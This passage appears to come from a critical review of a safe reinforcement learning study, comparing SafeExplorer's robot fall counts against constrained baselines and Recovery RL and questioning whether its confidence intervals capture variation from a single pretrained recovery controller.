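The comparisons with constrained methods are more mixed. SafeExplorer clearly had fewer falls than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Go1, and fewer than PPO-Lagrangian on Ant. Its differences from CPO on Ant and from both methods on HalfCheetah are within the variation between seeds.

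Its lead over the partial version of Recovery RL on Go1 depends on the batch. In the main comparison, the averages were 830 and 1,753 falls, a clear difference. In the tuning experiments, the partial version averaged 1,566 falls at the smallest trigger distance, 2,132 at the default and 2,963 at the largest. Only the last of these differed clearly from SafeExplorer's 830. Daneshmand and colleagues report p-values of 0.16 and 0.15 for the other two and describe them as unresolved. (The published means and standard deviations give about 0.05 and 0.09 with the same test, which is closer but still falls short of the usual cutoff.)

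SafeExplorer's intervals all reflect only part of the random variation, because every run on a given robot used the same recovery controller, which came from a single training run. The ten seeds show how much task training varies with that controller, but a controller trained from another seed might prevent fewer falls. Recovery RL's offline data may have the same problem, since Thananjeyan and colleagues don't say whether each seed had its own dataset. To measure this variation, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining for each seed and count its violations each time.
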